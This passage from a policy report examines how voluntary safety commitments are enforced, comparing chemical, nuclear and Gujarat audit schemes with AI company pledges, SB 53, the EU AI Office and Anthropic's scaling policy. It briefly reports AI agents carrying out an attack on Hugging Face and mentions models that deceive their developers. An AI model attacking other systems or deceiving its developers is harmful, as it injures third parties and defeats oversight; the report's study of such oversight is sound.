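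Firms that joined Responsible Care may have found pollution harder to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used the fact that a company joins with all its plants. A plant in Louisiana may become part of the program because its owner faces pressure over another plant in New Jersey, and that pressure should have no direct effect on pollution in Louisiana. They found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee on average. Some of their estimates suggest that it raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%, about as much as an average plant cut in a year.

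Accidents may be an exception. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two researchers estimated that membership lowered a plant's yearly risk of an accident by about two-thirds. An explosion can destroy a company's own property and kill its staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A code without penalties may be useful as advice when companies already want to prevent the harm.

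In 2002, a spokesman for the association answered its critics by citing new rules, namely a modernised management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member needed certification from an outside auditor.

Third-party certification made surprisingly little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

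The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked only whether a company had the required kind of management system. A company can have excellent procedures for setting targets and still set easy ones. Companies also hired their own auditors and faced no fine for a bad result. Certification therefore improved one part of detection but left judgment and punishment largely unchanged. The researchers could also have missed a weak effect, especially on accidents, which are rare.

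### Nuclear operators and INPO

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Like the chemical companies, they feared that one firm's accident would ruin them all, which is why Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). But they gave INPO far more means of enforcement than the chemical association had.

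Teams of INPO staff and experienced people from other operators visit each plant about every two years. They spend a week or two watching the staff work, then grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it has long shown them to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers whose business he is endangering. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums, and it won't insure a company that leaves INPO. This makes it very hard to leave, since a firm can hardly run a reactor without insurance.

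The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs all this with its power to close a reactor. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed the NRC's enforcement power behind it. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The following January, with the reactors still closed, INPO's president sent the owner's board a damning report on the company's management, and the top executives soon left. INPO had understood what was wrong well before the shutdown, but the owner acted on its judgment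 only when the company was already losing money every day.

Reactors became much more reliable during the 1980s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Outside checks also failed at times. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor, leaving less than a centimetre of steel lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over years, and inspections by both INPO and the NRC had missed it.

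INPO also succeeded because most nuclear operators in the 1980s were regional monopolies whose prices the state regulated, so an engineer who helped a neighbouring company fix its reactor was not helping a competitor. This is hard to copy in AI, where companies would be sending experts to inspect the secrets of their closest rivals.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to find nothing wrong, because a strict auditor may not be rehired. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill looked for signs of this in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), a study of labour inspections at factories that supply Western brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and when the same person had inspected the factory before.

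The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must have an environmental audit every year. Under the ordinary system, each factory hired its own auditor, often for less than a proper set of measurements would cost. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 factories into a group that kept the old system and a group with new rules:

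| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Pay | The factory paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed fee, with extra pay for accuracy in the second year |
| Checks on the auditor | Almost none | Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements |

The repeat measurements also showed that 59% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, while auditors under the old system had reported only 7%. A suspicious number of those auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Those who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

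The factories' average emissions then fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much factories normally differ), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator tended to save its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations.

Nobody knows which of the changes did the most good, because the factories got all of them together. Random assignment removes the auditor's fear of losing a client, central payment stops the client from controlling the fee, and repeat measurements make a false report risky. Each probably depends on the others. For example, an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no one checking the work could save money by not visiting the factory.

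A related experiment in Gujarat suggests that more inspection does little to raise compliance if it mostly finds violations that the regulator doesn't intend to punish. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four researchers doubled the rate at which the regulator's own staff inspected some factories, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers think this was because random visits found fewer extreme violators than visits the inspectors chose themselves, and only extreme violators faced serious penalties.

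Gujarat's auditors also had an easier task than the auditors that AI companies agreed to hire under the September accord. A second engineer can repeat a smoke measurement the next day and compare the two numbers. But two competent people could honestly disagree on whether a company's safeguards are adequate, so it would be hard to design an accuracy bonus for any but the more factual parts of an AI audit.

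### What the successes have in common

INPO and the reformed audits in Gujarat both seem to have changed companies' behavior, while certification under Responsible Care did not change it. Some differences between the three programs correspond to these results.

| | Who detected breaches | Who judged them | What followed a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care to 2004 | The company | The company | Gentle pressure from the association |
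| Responsible Care from 2005 | An auditor hired by the company | The same auditor, against a management standard | Possible loss of certification |
| INPO | Staff from INPO and other operators | INPO | Embarrassment before peers, higher premiums and possible action by the NRC |
| Gujarat, old system | An auditor hired by the factory | The regulator, using false readings | Rarely anything |
| Gujarat, new system | An auditor assigned at random | The regulator, using better readings | Possible closure for the worst polluters |

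In both successes, the inspectors did not depend on the company they were inspecting, and a public authority could shut the company down. Companies could not realistically opt out of either scheme, since operators needed insurance and the Gujarat audits were compulsory. The inspectors also checked conditions in the plant directly, in the control room or at the chimney, rather than relying on the company's description of its procedures. King and Lenox, drawing on Responsible Care alone, similarly suggested that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders".

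There are too few cases to tell which of these conditions is essential. It is safest to assume that a failure in any one of them can undermine the whole arrangement, as the old audits in Gujarat did even though the regulator already had the power to close factories.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) provides wider evidence on the regulator's role. It uses data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised the government that they would police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had poor records or had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions.

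The threats in this study came before the promise, so the result need not conflict with the usual case for penalties. A company that signs to make a regulator go away may lose interest once the regulator has gone. Steady surveillance afterwards gives it a continuing reason to comply. The study was not an experiment, though, and regulators presumably threaten the plants they trust least, so the threats may have reflected problems at those plants more than caused them.

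Most of the evidence from industry has this weakness, because companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the danger of adverse selection, in which a programme attracts the companies with most to hide. Responsible Care drew in the heavier polluters, and if they found pollution harder to cut, the programme would look less effective than it was. The smokers' contracts and the first White House commitments instead attracted those already inclined to comply, which would make such programmes look more effective than they are.

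The direction of the bias therefore depends on why companies join, and it could differ between two pledges in the same industry. Careful developers might accept an outside enforcer because they expect to pass, and careless ones because they need the reputation that comes with joining. Comparing signatories with non-signatories would mix both kinds of developer.

The Gujarat trial avoids the problem because the researchers randomly chose which factories got the new auditors, and no factory could refuse. However, the law already required these factories to accept an audit. The trial is therefore strong evidence that an independent auditor can make a legal duty work better, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a company could respond to its first honest audit by withdrawing from the scheme.

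## Who can enforce an AI company's commitments today

Unlike the factories in Gujarat, AI companies can turn away some of the people who might check on them. As of December 2026, the possible enforcers range from auditors the company hires to an EU office that can take a model off the European market.

| Enforcer | What it can see | Who judges a breach | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the White House accord | What the company shows them | The company's board | Nothing |
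| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic | Training and safety work from the inside | The evaluators report, but the company decides what to do | Nothing directly |
| California's Attorney General | Published policies, whistleblowers' reports, and documents obtained in an investigation | A court | Fines and court orders |
| EU AI Office | Internal documents and the models themselves | The European Commission, subject to appeal | Fines and limits on selling the model |
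| Consumers and investors who sue | Public statements, then internal documents if the case goes far enough | A court | Damages and court orders |
| Insurers and large customers | Whatever their contracts let them ask for | The insurer or customer | Higher premiums, or loss of cover or business |

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is one page long, under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it with the leaders of six companies. (The White House's later list of signatories gives SpaceX in place of xAI, which it owns.) According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promises four layers of control:

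1. The company monitors its models' "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that the models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator carries out its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

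The external auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", in words quoted by the Free Press Journal, but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A company with weak controls that work as designed would pass, much as chemical companies could pass a Responsible Care audit by having the right procedures. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, so auditors may eventually have a common standard to apply, though the companies they audit would write it.

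All the reports go to the company's own board. The accord makes no public body responsible for receiving them, and it states no consequences for a company that ignores it (Afreen, 2026, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*). Trump called it "morally binding". He told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. He expected the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA to deal with harmful uses. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which normally acts against companies that mislead their customers.

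The accord set no dates either. The White House announced some on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs. Stan lists what each company agreed to do:

| Date | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
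| 31 December 2026 | Publicly announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Convene independent board members to review compliance (an aim only) |

The dates make part of the accord easier to check. Anyone can see whether a company has announced a roadmap by New Year's Day, but outsiders can't easily tell whether its internal standards are in place or any good. A company that pledged only to aim to hold a board meeting can keep its pledge without holding one. Because the pledges remain voluntary, the task force can embarrass a company that misses a date but can't fine it under the accord.

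Supporters mostly defend the accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that it was not the only thing the companies would ever do, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called it a start, although he has argued for much stronger measures. Congress offered no quick alternative. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered the chamber's earlier AI proposals obsolete and agreement on new ones hard to reach. Within about four months of signing, six of the most important companies are due to have auditors and a common basic structure for oversight. A later law could build on both, and according to the accord, it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, went further and declared that the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety.

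Critics doubt that a company will act on bad news when nobody can force it to. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the outside auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Sacks answered that security laws would punish companies that neglect the problem. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would require legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

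Khanna's proposal would fix the accord's main defect with little delay. The companies will already have hired the auditors, so the government would only need to require a copy of their reports. Internal reports alone may not be enough. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had pushed for faster testing and disregarded staff warnings about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. If that account is right, people inside the company saw the danger but could not get their managers to act. The accord's second layer relies on an internal team that could be ignored in the same way.

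### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has promised outsiders much closer access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that every frontier company give a team of third-party evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not its rivals did. The team would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models are aligned, including during training.

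An ordinary outside test begins when the company hands over a finished model, but many of the disputed promises in this report concern earlier stages. OpenAI's disagreement with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, was about safeguards on the company's own use of the model. An evaluator who attends the meetings and can inspect the training runs is much more likely to notice such a problem, and may notice it before the release instead of months afterwards.

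Amodei wants the evaluators mainly to verify that companies are following a larger plan. In its second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they make their models more capable. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. A company is unlikely to slow down just because a rival says it has, but it might if someone it trusts can confirm this from inside the rival's offices.

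Better detection alone cannot deter every breach. In the first section's weak-detection case, a company gains $200 million from a breach, and getting caught costs it $100 million in reputation. Without a fine, it comes out $100 million ahead even if the evaluators are certain to catch and publicize the breach. The arrangement could still prevent careless breaches and those that are profitable only if they stay secret.

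How much the public learns depends on what the evaluators may publish. OpenAI gave METR sensitive information for its August 2025 report on GPT-5, on the condition that OpenAI's legal and communications teams approve the report. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could take it into account. But an evaluator with an employee's access sees far more secrets, which gives the company more reason to ask for a veto. A narrower rule would let the company remove trade secrets and security details, but not the evaluator's verdict on whether the company had kept a commitment.

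The Gujarat trial showed why it matters who pays an auditor. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. A charity can afford to work this way for a few assessments a year, but permanent teams at half a dozen companies would cost much more. If every developer paid a fee into a common fund, the fund could pay for these teams without any one company controlling its evaluators' income.

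Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave, and they work for an agency that can order it to change its conduct. Even these advantages are sometimes not enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had found many of the problems but were too slow to force the bank to fix them.

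Anthropic's evaluators start from a weaker position because Anthropic invited them and can end the arrangement. It could limit its freedom to do so by writing their access into its safety framework. California law would then govern their removal.

### How California turns a company's policy into a duty

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover subjects such as the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its protection of model weights, its use of outside assessors and the risks from using its own models internally. The company decides how demanding each part is.

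Under SB 53, a company that promises eight weeks of testing in its published framework and does only three has probably broken the law, even though no law requires eight weeks. Before 2026, it would have broken a promise but no law. SB 53 also prohibits the company from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

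Under SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and a court decides whether the company broke its framework. Most of the disputes described earlier had no independent judge. If the Attorney General had sued OpenAI under SB 53 over the February dispute, a judge would have had to decide whether the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, and would have considered OpenAI's reading alongside other arguments.

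California gets information from both developers and their employees. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Employees whose job is to manage these risks can report serious dangers or violations to the authorities, and the company may not punish them for it. These employees are probably the state's best source on breaches that never show up in a published document.

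Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains why the law is designed this way. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law relies on them to choose their own methods and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check the claims. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules. The alternatives are to set detailed requirements now, which could be out of date within a year, or to wait for more evidence while the dangers grow.

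The report concludes that the checking still needs work. California has to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment, and to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It also has to prepare for AI that automates AI research, which could make a company's models much more capable before anyone outside had seen them. These weaknesses matter more under SB 53 than they would under an ordinary safety law. If the state cannot verify what companies tell it, the law amounts to trust alone. (Several contributors have since changed jobs. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.)

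*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the attack on Hugging Face met SB 53's threshold for an incident report. The statute counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. A separate category covers models that deceive their own developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53 also requires OpenAI to follow its framework whether or not anyone is hurt, so the reporting threshold does not settle whether the company complied before the attack. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake in vetoing his broader bill, SB 1047.

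Officials have so far relied largely on older law, as in California's November suit against OpenAI, which is based on unfair competition and nuisance. The state is seeking civil penalties and an injunction. The injunction may be the more serious threat to a company of OpenAI's size, because a judge could order specific changes to how it tests its agents and hold it in contempt if it didn't comply.

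A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write weaker ones. A company that promises "appropriate" testing is much harder to sue than one that promises eight weeks of it. OpenAI's critics could build a case against it only because its framework was fairly specific. According to Ziosi, the questions California has to settle early include how detailed a framework should be. A minimum level of detail would help, and so would a rule for interpreting ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with insurance policies.

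New York has a law similar to SB 53 that creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Illinois requires an independent audit, which SB 53 does not. Afreen reports that California passed a law on audit standards in September 2026. Such standards could give auditors criteria other than what the company intended.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union relies less on what companies promise. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company can't lighten these duties by publishing a weaker framework. But the Act states them in very general terms, and the details come mostly from a voluntary code of practice.

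The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce an AI company's commitments since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, describes powers to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The Office can first ask for information, and if the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. The Commission decides whether there was a breach and sets the fine, up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

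These stages look like the enforcement pyramid, and the Office started at the bottom. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent developers formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies whose models pose systemic risks received extra questions about the duties above. Mätzler's firm, which represents developers in dealings with the Office, found it very cooperative before August. In its requests, the Office assumes that companies have since prepared, for instance by drafting their documents and either signing the code or finding another way to comply.

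Even a request for information can have some force, because a company can be fined for giving false or incomplete answers. The AI Office can demand any document in which OpenAI privately assigned its risk tiers, while an American critic can only ask whether one exists. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for businesses that build on the models. These businesses may know about problems that neither the developer nor the Office has noticed.

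The Office's unit that exercises these powers had 36 people in July 2026, a small staff for following a number of companies whose models may change several times a year. Hiring outside experts would help with evaluations, but the companies and the evaluators they use also want the same few specialists. With so few people, the Office will probably have to choose a few cases and rely on other companies to notice them.

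A company that signs the code of practice can point to it as evidence that it meets its legal duties. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission has said that such companies may receive more requests for information. Under the safety chapter, signatories commit to writing a framework, assessing their models against it and, in most cases, letting independent evaluators examine the models. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both are still subject to the Act.

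The code therefore rewards companies for joining without exempting those that don't, which is unusual among the voluntary schemes in this report. A developer could have avoided the White House accord's obligations by refusing to join, but one that refuses the code must still satisfy the regulator and only loses a convenient way to do so.

The AI Act also lets the Commission make a voluntary commitment binding. If the Commission is concerned about a systemic risk, it can begin a structured dialogue with the company, which may offer to take certain measures. The Commission can then make that offer binding by decision. The company ends the case on terms it helped write, and the Commission gets a specific, enforceable promise without first having to prove a breach. The procedure resembles a negotiated settlement more than a pledge, since the company makes its offer under the threat of something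 worse. That may be why the result deserves more confidence than a promise volunteered when nothing is at stake.

### Consumer protection

US consumer law has long covered some voluntary promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements mislead consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2011, for example, it charged Facebook with deceiving users by breaking privacy promises that no law had required the company to make.

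The FTC's treatment of Facebook was close to a graduated sanction. Facebook paid nothing in the first settlement, but accepted an order that forbade further deception and required outside assessments of its privacy practices for 20 years. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about a month's revenue, to settle the FTC's allegation that it had violated the order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive promise, but violating an order can lead to a large fine.

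The case also shows that this method can be slow and unreliable. Eight years passed between the first charges and the fine, and an AI company that releases a new model every few months could release many models in that time. PwC, which carried out the assessments, reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had by then obtained data on tens of millions of users. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, now called Meta, of violating the later order too.

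An AI safety promise would be harder to enforce in this way. Most people choose a chatbot because it is useful, so a court might doubt that many customers relied on a clause about monitoring internal use. The FTC has acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, such as DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". But in December 2025 the agency set aside its order against the AI writing service Rytr, citing the Trump administration's AI policy, so it may be reluctant to open a case over a safety framework.

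State consumer law offers another route to enforcement, as the November suit against OpenAI shows. In the late 1990s the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike in California over its public claims about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that the Constitution protected its statements as part of a public debate. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that they could count as commercial speech, which false-advertising law covers, and the parties settled the following year. The same argument could apply to an AI company's claims about how carefully it tests its models. But since California voters changed the law in 2004, private plaintiffs, unlike the Attorney General, must have lost money or property to bring such a case.

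### Investors and private lawsuits

A company that sells shares has to tell investors the truth about things that affect the value of those shares, so investors have a claim if they lose money because the company misled them about safety. After the explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine, shareholders sued over the company's statements about its safety record. The case settled for $265 million.

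Courts are less willing to enforce general statements of principle. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had violated its code of conduct, which he had publicly promoted. Shareholders sued, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017 because the code was "inherently aspirational". On this reasoning, an AI company would face little legal risk for telling investors that it put safety first, but it could face considerable risk if it falsely told them that it had completed the tests its framework requires.

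This route is becoming more important because AI developers are turning to public markets. Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu, and Duball reports that it also mentioned "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such warnings partly protect the company, since investors can't easily complain about a danger that the prospectus described, but they do not protect a company that misstates what it is doing about the danger. Investors' losses are also a poor measure of the harm to everyone else, since shareholders have no loss to sue over when a breach puts the public at risk but raises the share price.

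People harmed by an AI system can sue without relying on any pledge. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed the class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in a San Francisco court. The computer-fraud statute they use generally requires that the defendant acted knowingly, so the case may depend largely on whether a company acts knowingly when agents outside its control carry out an attack. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm on its own, but the plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case.

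A broken safety promise might be useful evidence for such plaintiffs. If a company described a safeguard as necessary in its own framework, it will find it awkward to tell a jury that leaving the safeguard out was reasonable. Lawsuits can also make public internal documents that no auditor has been allowed to publish. But lawsuits come late, and people usually can't sue over a near miss that hurt nobody.

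### Promises with someone on the other side

Contract law is little help in enforcing most safety pledges, because a company that makes a promise to the whole world usually receives nothing specific in exchange and owes performance to no one in particular. It is more useful when a company makes a promise in order to get something from someone.

In 2025, OpenAI needed to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The Attorneys General of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop the change, because OpenAI's parent is a charity. In October they agreed not to, in return for commitments about how the new company would govern itself. Under one commitment, a safety committee of the nonprofit's board would keep the power to halt a model's release. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, also secured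 advance notice of significant changes in governance. The committee belongs to OpenAI, so the company still makes the first judgement about what is safe. But the two Attorneys General can hold OpenAI to a written agreement, and they have legal powers over the charity that signed it.

Insurers could in principle do for AI what the nuclear operators' mutual insurer does for reactors. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it. The law also requires nuclear operators to carry insurance, while SB 53 does not require it of AI developers, the largest of which could pay many claims themselves.

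Large customers can put more immediate pressure on the companies. Under an executive order of July 2025, federal agencies must include terms on political neutrality in their contracts for language models. If an agency cancels because the supplier broke those terms, the supplier must pay to remove its system. A similar clause could require a supplier to follow its safety framework. The customer would judge whether the supplier had broken the clause, and could act much faster than a court.

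The government could also use its power to penalize a company for keeping a safety commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic followed its own rules and refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by moving to label the company a supply chain risk, which is a serious penalty.

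## What it costs to leave or rewrite a commitment

In the first section's model, a company leaves a pledge when leaving costs less than staying, so the exit cost, *X*, limits every other penalty. To keep the company in the pledge, *X* also has to be larger than it first appears, because leaving frees the company from the pledge at the next release and every one after it.

A flat fine slightly above 200 deters a firm that gains 100 from each breach, has a 50% chance of getting caught, and values the gain on each occasion 10% less than on the one before. If the firm leaves, it keeps the full gain, worth 100 on this occasion, 90 on the next, 81 on the one after, and so on, for a total of 1,000. A one-time exit fee would have to exceed 1,000, about five times the fine, to keep the firm in. A recurring cost works better, because the firm gains nothing by leaving if it loses a contract worth slightly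 more than 100 on each occasion.

Cheap exit weakens rising penalty schedules most, because they rely on the later, larger penalties to deter violations. Suppose the fines are 20, 80 and 320, and a firm can resign for 60 even after it gets caught. The firm will pay the first fine but resign rather than pay the second, so the third will never be paid.

### Three ways out

A company can withdraw from a commitment. Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had promised to bring their lending into line with climate targets, in December 2024. The five other largest American banks followed within about a month, and the alliance closed in October 2025. Republican politicians had been attacking the alliance, so staying had a downside too. The banks paid no fee to leave, and each departure made the next one less conspicuous.

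Rewriting a commitment usually attracts less attention than leaving it, because the company's name stays on the pledge. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out building weapons, and in February 2025 Google published a new version without that promise. The companies that promised at Seoul to have a safety framework can also weaken the framework and still have one.

The third way is a clause that relaxes a rule if rivals do not follow it. A company that uses such a clause can truthfully claim to have kept its word. Anthropic's policy has at different times contained a firm promise and a clause of this kind, and it has also been completely rewritten, so it is the most useful case to follow in detail.

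### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each higher level required stricter protections. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases if its models reached a level whose requirements it could not yet meet, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

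In a footnote to that version, Anthropic also stated that danger from other companies' language models could not make the same danger acceptable in its own. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, in which Anthropic would have loosened its rules only in consultation with governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

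The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. According to GovAI, it now covered any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements if it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. The main text still contained the pause. Under the May 2025 version, the last to include the pause, Anthropic would first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would take the model out of service or delete its weights, and stop training any model at least as capable until the company's security was good enough.

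A careful reader could have known from 2024 that the promise was conditional, but the condition was in a footnote. The executive summary described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### A second document for California

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. Just before the law took effect in January 2026, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as significantly thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the policy, which Anthropic treats as voluntary.

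Anthropic says it keeps two documents because it wants the voluntary policy to focus on the worst risks, and the law defines "catastrophic risk" in its own way. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the legal document has to be the weaker one.

Separating the voluntary policy from the compliance framework probably made little difference to the cost of the February rewrite. SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons, which Anthropic did anyway. The separation matters more for breaches, because California will find it much harder to sue Anthropic for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy than for breaking one in the compliance framework. Any notice period or right of access for evaluators would need to be in the compliance framework to have clear legal force.

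### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic divided its old commitments into steps it would take regardless of what its rivals did and recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training, or withdraw the model | Publish the risk and explain the decision to go ahead |
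| Security against theft by states | Expected or required at the higher thresholds | A recommendation to the industry |
| First threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A model that can double the pace of AI progress |
| Plans for better safeguards | Standards that a model must meet | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reports on risk | Summaries when a model comes out | A full report every three to six months, including some internal models |

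Version 3.0 changed what Anthropic would be obliged to do when its models became more dangerous. GovAI points out that it did not lower the protections already in place.

Two new mechanisms replaced the pause. Risk Reports must state how dangerous the company thinks its models are, even if the answer is unwelcome, and why the benefits justify going ahead. If the argument depends on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only for extremely capable models, and only if the public version of the report omits important information.

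The Frontier Safety Roadmap relies on embarrassment to hold Anthropic to its goals. The company publishes dated goals for itself and reports whether it met them. In October 2026 it retired a goal that it had completed almost three months early, which was to build an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards on biological weapons. It had already completed two others by April. These are real results, but the company chose goals it expected to be able to meet and judged for itself whether it had met them.

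Later versions moved slightly back towards the old promise. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. By July, it had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy did not cover.

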